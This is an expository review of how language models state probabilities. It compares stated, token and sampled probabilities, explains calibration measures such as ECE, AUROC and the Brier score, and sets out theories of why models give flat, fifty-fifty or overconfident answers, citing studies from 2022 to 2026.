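# Stated probabilities from language models, and when they default to flat or hedged answers

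## What it means to ask a language model for a probability

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots run on such models, and a user can ask one how likely it is that an answer is right or that an event will happen by a certain date. The model replies with a number, such as "70%", which researchers call a verbalised or stated probability. Users can get this number even when the company that runs the model gives no access to its inner workings. It is less clear what the number means. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, ask whether it is more than "calibrated rhetoric", a figure that sounds right but has little to do with any uncertainty inside the model.

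One might expect a model without a usable estimate to give a neutral answer, such as 50% or an even split among the options. This is hard to test without first distinguishing several quantities and patterns with similar names.

### How a model writes a number

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the text so far, and its output layer gives a score $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

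$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Setting $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens. The program then samples one token from these probabilities, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and repeats the step. A token probability is the probability that the output layer gives to a particular next token.

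A model produces a written "70%" by the same procedure. Suppose it has answered a question and the text now ends with "Probability that this is correct:". The output layer might give 0.45 to "90", 0.30 to "95", 0.05 to "70" and the rest to other tokens. If the model samples "70", the reader sees 70%. The 0.05 was the chance of the model writing "70" at that point, while the 70% is a claim about whether the answer is correct. Neither is the probability the model gave to the answer when writing it. Only the chosen token is added to the text, not its probability. Later steps can draw on the model's activations (the numerical states inside the network) from earlier positions, so uncertainty about the answer may well influence the written figure. But the procedure doesn't copy the answer's probability into that figure, so any agreement between the two has to come from training.

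Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They treat a response as a reasoning trace $r$, an answer $a$ and a confidence $c$, and they model $c$ as drawn from a finite set of values, with probabilities that depend on the question, the reasoning and the answer. The stated number is literally text, as an early experiment illustrates. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, found signs that their version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would write a figure such as 96% only if that exact token had appeared in its training examples.

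### Stated probability, token probability and sampled frequency

For a hypothetical question with four options, A to D, a researcher can assign probabilities to the options in three ways, and the results need not agree.

| Option | Token probability | Sampled frequency (20 runs) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 (16 runs) | 0.25 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 (3 runs) | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 (1 run) | 0.25 |
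| D | 0.05 | 0.00 (0 runs) | 0.25 |

The token probabilities come from ending the prompt with "Answer:" and reading the probability the output layer gives each letter. The sampled frequencies come from asking the model the question 20 times and counting its answers. The stated probabilities are the numbers the model writes when the user asks for one per option. If the user asks only how sure the model is of A, the same model might write 95%, which matches none of the columns.

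Token probabilities look like the most direct of these measures, but they attach to wording. Lin and colleagues made the objection early: a claim that a speaker can phrase in many ways may get a low probability in each phrasing, however secure the claim itself. Lettered options get round this, since each answer is then a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, considered it crucial that the model sees the options first, because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for the same probability. Longer answers raise a further problem, since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with length. Researchers often take the geometric mean over the answer's $m$ tokens instead:

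$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)^{1/m}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ the part of the answer already written.

An answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before them, so the answers' correctness stayed the same. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer. A reported token probability is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

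Sampled frequency is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. If that answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, its frequency is 0.6. When the model replies with a single letter at $T=1$, the frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of runs grows, because each run is a draw from that same distribution. The two can differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, since the reasoning may vary between runs and change the probability of each letter. For open questions, the researcher also has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same. Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat one mistake in every run, as Meyer and colleagues observed for some of the errors in their sample.

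Researchers use the name P(True) for two different measures. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced it, show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of the "(A)" option. This is a token probability, although the question is about confidence. Meyer and colleagues use the same name for a figure that the model writes in a second reply, which is a stated probability. The two kinds of probability can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on the same items.

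### Flat, fifty-fifty and constant reports

People who call a model's probabilities "uniform" or "hedged" may mean any of several patterns. A flat report gives every listed option the same, or nearly the same, probability, as in the stated column of the table above. A fifty-fifty report gives a figure at or near 50% for a yes-or-no question. Constant reports give the same figure for nearly every question, whatever its difficulty. That figure can be anything, so a model that writes 95% after every answer is giving constant reports without hedging.

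A flat report and a fifty-fifty report are the same when there are exactly two options, but they differ when there are four. Suppose the user asks a separate question about each option instead of listing all four together. A model that answers 50% each time has given four mutually exclusive options a total of 200%, whereas a flat report gives each of them 25%, for a total of 100%. Whether an apparently neutral answer is coherent can therefore depend on the form of the question alone. A flat report can also be exactly right, as it is for the roll of a fair die. It can be called a default only on questions where some options deserve more probability than others, or where the model's samples or token probabilities already favour one of them.

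Entropy gives a measure of flatness. For a distribution with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest, at $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ options share it equally. In the invented example the stated distribution has the maximum for four options, 2 bits. The token probabilities have about 1.32 bits and the sampled frequencies about 0.88.

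A flat distribution over the options in one question is different from a flat spread of stated confidences across many questions. If a model states one confidence for each of 1,000 questions, and 100 of those figures fall in each tenth of the scale from 0 to 100%, the histogram is uniform. Yet most of the reports are far from neutral, since only 200 figures lie between 40% and 60%. If a model instead writes 25, 25, 25, 25 for every four-option question, each report has maximum entropy, but the histogram of its figures has a single bar and an entropy of zero. For single answers, the histograms of real models mostly fit neither case, because the figures bunch on a few high values. In the three models that Wang and colleagues sampled on mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

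### Calibration, discrimination and the scores that mix them

A stated probability is calibrated if it agrees with frequency: of the answers that a model marks 70%, about 70% are right. Writing $C$ for the stated confidence and $Z$ for correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the condition is $\Pr(Z=1 \mid C=c)=c$ for every value $c$ that the model uses. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

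$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

with $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$. The choice of bins is up to the researcher, and it can matter. In a comparison by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the ECE of a confidence estimate taken from the models' activations fell from 0.050 to 0.034 with the move from 15 bins to 10.

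Discrimination is the degree to which right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win, so a useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

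The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model writes $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2 = p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on what the model writes. The second is zero only when $c=p$, so the model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

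An example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them easy for it and half hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, for a total of 60. The table compares five ways it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.3 on hard | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
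| 0.5 on every question | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 on every question | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 on easy, 0.95 on hard | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it states 0.6 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because all the answers fall in one bin and 60% of them are right. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, but the figure doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. If it instead states 0.9 for half the answers and 0.3 for the other half, and 90% and 30% of them are right, it is just as well calibrated and its Brier score falls to 0.15, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher figure, with ties counted as half. Of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, the right answer has the higher figure in 1,575 and 750 are ties, so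 the AUROC is 1,950/2,400, or about 0.81.

The last row of the table has the worst ECE and Brier score, but its AUROC equals that of the best row. A model that writes 0.99 for easy questions and 0.95 for hard ones is badly overconfident, but it still separates them as well as the calibrated version does. Someone who knew the accuracy behind each figure could recover the calibrated probabilities by replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.3. If a model gives every question the same probability, replacing that figure can't separate the easy questions from the hard ones.

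Meteorologists showed long ago that the Brier score equals reliability (the squared calibration error), minus resolution (how far accuracy at each stated value departs from overall accuracy), plus uncertainty (the score that comes from always stating the overall accuracy). In the second row of the table that is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. Ghosh and colleagues applied this split to five small models of the Qwen2.5 family, which chose among five confidence labels, from "certain" to "no idea", that were then turned into probabilities. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, this verbal signal had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 against 0.070), but its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). After calibration, the verbal signal stayed near the overall accuracy and gave little information about any particular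 answer. The models were small and the figures came from labels, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in larger systems. It does show that a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a stated probability carries information.

### The first experiments

The term "verbalized probability" comes from Lin and colleagues, though they credit the writer Gwern Branwen with getting GPT-3 to express uncertainty about trivia questions in 2020. They wanted a model to state its uncertainty about a claim, as a person does, without anyone reading its token probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example held a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. The confidence was GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of problem, so if it solved 44% of one kind of subtraction problem, every answer of that kind got "44%". In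 another version, the model learned to use five words instead of numbers. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", which suggests that the model learned what the labels stood for from the training data and gained little from their ordinary meaning.

The more important test was on other kinds of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 100, the written numbers did best, with a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant chosen on the training set and 0.374 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability did best at 0.104, while the written numbers scored 0.155, no better than the constant at 0.153. So even in this first study, whether the written numbers beat a constant depended on the test set. The evidence supports Lin and colleagues' argument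 that GPT-3 was not simply writing out its token probabilities, since the two signals differed in how well they carried over to new problems and their performance was only moderately correlated across types of problem.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied the same kind of self-knowledge, mainly with measures other than written numbers. Their models had up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and most had not gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. The values near 50% were the probabilities the models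 assigned to one of two letters, not numbers they wrote, so they are not an early case of models stating 50% by default.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability of answering a given question correctly, before any answer is proposed. The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 samples, and the prediction came from an extra output attached to the network. After training on trivia alone, the largest model separated the trivia questions it could answer from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. On a test of completing story passages, it predicted low probabilities throughout, with an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431. Adding story passages and two other kinds of task to the training improved those figures to 0.853 and 0.108. The researchers had also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage,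 in steps of 10 from 0% to 100%. They hoped this would carry over better to new kinds of question, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and used the extra output instead.

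## Theory: what a stated probability could report, and why it might be flat

Lin, Kadavath and their colleagues treated a model's confidence as something the right method could bring out, whether through written numbers, token probabilities or an extra output attached to the network, but they said less about what that confidence is. If a model writes "70%" after an answer, the figure might correspond to a belief-like state inside the model, or to how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. It might be an estimate of how hard such questions usually are, which an outsider could make without access to the model. Or it might just be the figure a person would probably write at that point in a text.

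These can differ for a single answer. Suppose a model is asked for the date of a minor battle 20 times and gives the same wrong date each time, so its answers show no uncertainty. It might still write 60%, because such dates are usually hard to get right or because historians write about them cautiously. Anyone who says the 60% reflects the model's internal uncertainty therefore has to specify which uncertainty they mean.

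### Credences and bridge principles

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. On the usual account, credences and desires together explain what people do, so someone who is 90% sure of rain and dislikes getting wet takes an umbrella. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have credences and whether current methods could measure them. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Lin and colleagues, for example, warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person and still be dishonest about its own state, which would not matter to researchers who only wanted useful numbers.

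Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and such probes do better than chance. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the information works as a belief or comes in degrees attached to particular propositions.

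Keeling and Street then ask whether a stated probability would reveal a credence if the model had one. A single reply can't do this directly, because the program samples it from several figures the model might have written. Repeating the question gives better evidence. If a model is asked 100 times whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it writes 95% most often and nearly always between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% is a reasonable guess. But the spread of replies also depends on the temperature and sampling method, which the user chooses. They suggest that a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full vocabulary would remove this distortion, but they still see no explanation of why a credence would show up in the replies. Averaging the runs can also mislead, since a model that writes 10% in half its runs and 90% in the other half has a mean of 50% without ever writing 50%.

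Token probabilities avoid the lottery of sampling, but they belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They examine three. Suppose that after the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model's output layer gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
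| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "yes", "Sure" and other equivalents of "Yes" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.10 |
| Unrelated tokens | 0.05 |

Under the simple bridge principle, the model's credence is the probability of "Yes", or 0.60. This ignores "Sure", which would affirm the claim just as well. The additive principle sums over all the affirmative tokens and gives 0.75. But the same method gives the denial a credence of only 0.10, and the two don't add up to 1, because some probability goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny. The normalised principle removes that remainder by dividing by the total for both sides:

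$$cr(X)=\frac{\sum_{t\in \text{yes}}p(t\mid s_X)}{\sum_{t\in \text{yes}}p(t\mid s_X)+\sum_{t\in \text{no}}p(t\mid s_X)}$$

where $s_X$ is the prompt asking about proposition $X$. The credence is now 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. Keeling and Street reject this version too, since it discards "Probably" along with the unrelated tokens, although "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim. Including it brings in a second scale. The token has a 0.10 chance of appearing, and the word itself conveys a degree of confidence, perhaps 70%. A researcher could multiply the two, but would have to choose the 70% and would also be treating a plain "Yes" as complete certainty.

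A bridge principle that solved this would still have to handle paraphrases. "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" means the same thing but may produce different token probabilities, so any bridge principle has to favour one wording arbitrarily. Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers shows that changing the prompt can have a large effect.

These arguments refute the idea that a credence is just a token probability. They are weaker against the claim that token probabilities are evidence about confidence, since a measurement can be informative without being identical to what it measures. Kadavath and colleagues found that lettered multiple-choice answers with higher token probabilities were right more often, which would be hard to explain if token probabilities were unrelated to confidence.

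### Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) reach a similar conclusion without asking whether models have credences. They argue that token probabilities and event probabilities would differ even in an ideal model, because a model can be doing different tasks when it produces a word.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text about the coin should write "heads" as often as such texts do, and writers may favour "heads" for reasons unrelated to the coin. A model that has to predict the next toss should always write "heads", with a token probability of 1, because it will then be right 70% of the time. If it wrote "heads" in only 70% of its runs, it would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Neither model's token probability is a good estimate of the coin's chance of landing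 heads. But a model asked for that chance can write "70%", which Wagner and Abend call second-order prediction because the output is itself a probability.

They argue that a token probability matches the probability of an unobserved event only if two conditions hold: the speaker's estimate is correct (correct belief), and the speaker chooses answers at random in proportion to that estimate (faithful reporting). As the coin example shows, a speaker who wants to be right has no reason to choose answers this way. Text may also violate the correct belief condition. One study they cite found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

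The training stages fit this distinction. Pretraining teaches a model the distribution of text, while the later reward-based stage scores single responses, so the reward is highest when all the probability goes to the best response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers have often made a category error when they find token probabilities above accuracy in post-trained models and call this a failure of calibration. In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine between next-word probability and pre-test probability, which is a doctor's estimate, before any test, of how likely a patient is to have a disease.

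The written number may still be inaccurate. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that these do better than token-based estimates. They attribute the errors to limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and see no fundamental obstacle to better training. Their argument holds for a speaker who aims to give an accurate number. But if training rewards only correct answers, or replies that people like, a model's percentages may reflect its estimates no more faithfully than its wording does. The argument therefore shows that a stated probability is the right kind of output for the purpose, but not that any particular one comes from an estimate.

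### Four tests

If a stated probability carries information about a model's uncertainty, it should have several properties that researchers can check without first deciding whether models have credences.

If a stated probability reflects the model's assessment of its own answer, it should vary with the difficulty of the question. But this variation isn't enough to show that the model is assessing its answer. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the training figures were accuracies for whole types of arithmetic problem, so a model could have learned to recognise the type instead. A stricter test compares questions that look equally hard to an outsider but on which the model's own accuracy differs.

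The stated probability should also depend causally on a signal inside the model. A correlation between activations and stated confidence is not enough, because both could be responding to the wording of the question. If an experimenter changes the signal without changing the text, the stated probability should move in the predicted direction. The experimenter also has to show that the signal tracks the model's own errors, because a signal for how difficult people find the question could pass the same test.

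A stated probability should mean the same thing in any format. A model that writes "70%" should write about 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and about 30% when asked for the chance that the answer is wrong. Paraphrasing the question shouldn't change the number much either. The paraphrase objection that Keeling and Street raise about token probabilities also applies here, because a stated number that depends heavily on wording can't reveal a single underlying estimate.

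Finally, the number should be consistent with the model's related judgements and choices. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and the chance of rain and cold together can't exceed the chance of rain. If a model gives its answer a 70% chance of being right, it should choose a prize for being right over a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of the same prize, but choose a ticket with an 80% chance over either. Choices matter here because credences are supposed to explain behaviour.

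Uninformative reports can pass some of these tests. If a model answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100% and rephrasing changes nothing, but the figure never varies with difficulty. A model that imitates a careful person well could give probabilities that vary with difficulty, stay the same across formats and are coherent, so the best way to detect the imitation is to experiment on the model's internals.

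### Equal shares for the listed options

One explanation of flat reports is that the model follows the principle of indifference, which gives each of $k$ possibilities a probability of $1/k$ when there is no reason to favour any of them.

If a model divides probability equally among the options, its answer depends on how the question lists them. In a four-team tournament, a model that knows nothing about the teams would give Team A 25% if the user lists all four. If the user offers only "Team A" and "another team", Team A gets 50%. If the user lists all four but splits one rival's victory into "wins in normal time" and "wins on penalties", Team A gets 20%, although its chances have not changed. A careful reader would notice that "another team" covers three teams and go back to 25%, but many questions have no basic units like these to count.

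The same difficulty affects ignorance about a probability itself. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace represented this ignorance by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. But as Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) point out in *The Bayesian Sampler*, the values are no longer equally likely when the same quantity is expressed in another way. If $p$ is the chance that a bent coin lands heads, then $p^2$ is the chance of two heads in two tosses. Treating all values of $p$ as equally likely gives a 50% chance that $p$ is below one half. Treating all values of $p^2$ as equally likely gives 25%, because $p$ is below one half exactly when $p^2$ is below one quarter.

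If a model applies indifference to the options as written, its reports should move to the new $1/k$ whenever an experimenter splits or merges options, even if its samples strongly favour one of them. Splitting affects human judgements too. Zhu and colleagues describe experiments in which people's separate estimates of the chances of death from heart attack, from cancer and from other natural causes almost always add up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. So a change after splitting isn't enough to show indifference, but a move from exactly 50% to exactly 25% when two options become four would be strong evidence of it.

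Equal shares can be a sound choice for someone who really has no information. For a yes-or-no question, a stated 50% gives a Brier score of 0.5² = 0.25 whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. No other figure offers as good a guarantee. A forecaster who writes 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster writes $c$, the expected score beats 0.25 only when

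$$(c-p)^2 < \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

that is, when the truth is closer to the stated figure than to one half. Writing 90% therefore pays only if the true chance is above 70%. A model that can't tell which side of one half the truth lies on does well to write 50%.

The guarantee doesn't extend to writing 50% for each of several exclusive options. If exactly one of four options is true, the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. Writing 25% for each gives a lower total, 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, whichever option is true. This is an instance of a theorem that Zhu and Griffiths (2024) cite in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*: for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set closer to the truth.

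### A pull toward one half from small samples

Hedged reports could also come from an estimate that rests on little evidence. Zhu and colleagues developed the Bayesian Sampler to explain human judgements. In this model, a person who wonders how likely something is recalls or imagines $N$ cases and counts the number $S$ in which it happens. Taking $S/N$ as the answer would produce extreme judgements from small samples. After a single success, the estimate would be 100%. The person instead combines the count with a prior expectation about probabilities in general, which has the same effect as adding $b$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures:

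$$\hat{P}=\frac{S+b}{N+2b}$$

With a true probability of 0.9, five samples and $b=1$, the average count is 4.5 and the average estimate is 5.5/7, or about 0.79. With no samples, the estimate is one half. The authors see this pull toward the middle as rational because the estimates, though biased, are more accurate on average than raw frequencies if the prior is roughly right.

The strength of the pull depends on both $N$ and $b$. To see what a realistic prior might look like, Zhu and colleagues combined data on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" appear in a large collection of British English with the numbers that people assigned to those phrases. The values clustered near 0 and 1, and the best-fitting $b$ was 0.27. The table gives the average estimate for a true probability of 0.9 and the highest estimate the formula allows, reached when every sample is a success.

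| Samples $N$ | Average, $b=1$ | Highest, $b=1$ | Average, $b=0.27$ | Highest, $b=0.27$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

If a language model worked this way, its reports would be conservative but not flat, and they would keep the order of the underlying probabilities. It would rarely report very high probabilities unless it had the equivalent of many samples or a weak prior. With $b=1$, it would need at least 18 samples, all successes, to report 95%.

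Judgements about related events offer a sharper test. For any two events, probability theory requires that

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

Under the Bayesian Sampler, each estimate has the same constant $b/(N+2b)$ added to it on average. Consider an identity whose terms should sum to zero. If it has two positive terms and one negative, one constant is left over, so with $N=5$ samples and $b=1$ the estimates sum to 1/7, or about 0.14, on average. The deviation is twice as large if there are two more positive terms than negative ones, and the constants cancel if there are equally many of each. Experiments on people have found this pattern.

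Zhu and Griffiths looked for it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half about politics and society by 2025. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of the single events and of combinations such as "X and Y" or "X or Y". They told the models to reply only with a number between 0 and 1. They ran each model at temperature 0 and also asked every question five times at temperature 1 to see how much the replies varied.

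In all four models, the deviations followed the human pattern. They were near zero where the positive and negative terms balanced and larger where the positive terms outnumbered the negative ones. Deviations were smaller on average in the larger model of each family, though no model was fully coherent. As in people, replies also varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1, an inverted U that the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

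This evidence fits the Bayesian Sampler, but it also fits other explanations. As Zhu and Griffiths note, someone who answered 0.5 to everything would produce similar deviations. So would someone who answered 0.95 to everything, since one unmatched term leaves 0.95 and two leave 1.9. The deviations therefore show that the numbers contain a constant component, but not that they shrink toward one half. The answers can't be strictly constant, because they vary between replies. The inverted U is less informative than it looks, because the variance of any quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ can't exceed $m(1-m)$, so it must be small when $m$ is near 0 or 1.

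A rival theory from psychology, probability theory plus noise, makes the same predictions for these averages. It assumes that a person counts cases without any prior but misreads each one with probability $d$, which gives an average estimate of $(1-2d)P+d$. This equals the Bayesian Sampler's average when $d=b/(N+2b)$. The theories differ on individual replies. With five samples, a true probability of 0.9 and $d=1/7$, a noisy counter reads all five cases as successes about 30% of the time and reports 100%, while the Bayesian Sampler with $b=1$ never goes above 86%. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't separate the theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they conjecture a mathematical parallel between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference. Because their derivation assumes that a model truthfully reports its underlying probability, the experiment isn't evidence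 that stated probabilities reflect internal uncertainty. It does show that they fail the coherence test in a regular way.

### Fifty-fifty as a figure of speech

In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) examined surveys that had asked for the probabilities of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The answers had an odd extra peak at 50. In two studies, the peak vanished when respondents were given a scale with explicit response options instead of a blank to fill in. The researchers concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea, rather than a numerical probability.

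Later work supports the role of wording. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute the excess of 50s to the phrase "fifty-fifty" coming to mind when people answer an open question. They developed two ways to estimate how many 50s a numerical scale would have produced and to redistribute the rest, and applied them to expert judgements on groundwater pollution. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that purely verbal probabilities were more susceptible to the fifty-fifty blip than numbers or words combined with numbers. A figure of 50 can also mean "average". According to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, many people in Britain may have felt that an average risk of dying from the disease was about 50%, or the middle of a slider.

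Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up the human habit of using 50% to mean "I don't know". Their answers would then peak at exactly 50%, with far fewer at 45% or 55%. If models respond to format as people do, the peak should shrink when the prompt shows a numerical scale with labelled options. The Bayesian Sampler, by contrast, predicts a gradual shift toward the middle. It can produce exactly 50% when the sample is empty or evenly split, but it gives no reason for the peak to disappear when the response format changes. The principle of indifference also gives exactly 50% for two options, but it gives 25% for each of four. A model that uses "fifty-fifty" as an idiom might instead write 50% for each of the four when asked about them in separate questions.

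Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, separated the two meanings by asking 1,020 respondents directly whether each probability was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. An experimenter could ask a model the same question, but the reply would also be generated text and would need checking against the model's behaviour.

In the English phrases that Zhu and colleagues analysed, most of the weight lay near 0 and 1, so a model that copied general usage would tend toward confident figures. Imitation would explain a report of 50% only if the question resembled contexts in which people admit that they have no idea.

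### Caution learned in post-training

Developers' choices during post-training could also produce hedging. If the people who rate a model's replies prefer caution on medical, legal or political questions, training may teach the model to avoid stating probabilities near 0% or 100% on those subjects, regardless of what it would otherwise estimate.

Wagner and Abend imagine a model that, when asked about the shape of the Earth, answers "round" in 80% of its runs, "flat" in 10% and "not sure" in the rest, based on a 2022 survey of American adults. They would prefer a single reply that describes the range of opinion, and they cite work finding that models trained on human feedback move toward such replies. This habit becomes a problem if it carries over to probabilities, because a model that has learned to present both sides might write 50% for a claim that people dispute even though the evidence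 for it is strong. Wagner and Abend argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth 10% just because 10% of people believe in it.

If this explanation is right, a model will hedge more on some topics than on others even when it is equally uncertain about them. An experimenter could choose two questions, one about the chemistry of a dye and one about the safety of a medicine, that a model answers the same way in 19 of 20 runs and with the same accuracy. If the model writes 95% for the dye and 60% for the medicine, neither the number of options nor the spread of its answers explains the gap. The model's pretrained version should show a smaller gap, or none. Forecasts of elections or wars are a poor test on their own because they are sensitive but also hard to get right, so a cautious figure could be justified.

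If post-training is the proposed explanation, it needs to predict in advance the direction of the effect and which topics will attract hedging. Otherwise it could explain almost any result. Raters may reward hedged replies, but they may equally reward confident-sounding ones, which would raise stated probabilities. Their preference for familiar text (typicality bias) may also narrow the range of answers a model gives.

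These mechanisms can also work together. Training might determine which topics a model treats cautiously, while the model expresses that caution as 50% because people do. An experiment could test for this by varying both the topic and the response scale. If both mechanisms were at work, switching to a labelled scale would remove the peak at exactly 50 on sensitive questions, but the answers would still be less confident than those on equally difficult neutral questions.

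## Prompting experiments on single answers: reports near the top of the scale

In most experiments where a user asks a language model a question and then asks how likely the answer is to be right, the model has given a high probability, often well above its accuracy. One would expect middling probabilities if everyday idiom or post-training made models cautious.

The design of these experiments has changed little since 2023. A researcher takes questions with known answers and asks the model for an answer and a single probability that this answer is correct, on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, in either one reply or two. A program extracts both, checks the answer against the reference and computes calibration and discrimination over all the questions. A model that can only guess among four options should report 25%, and among ten options 10%, so even a report of 50% implies that the model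 can do better than guess.

### Early results

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots trained on human preferences: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They suspected that this training makes token probabilities less well calibrated, and they found this effect in Llama 2. Their basic prompt asked for only a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct.

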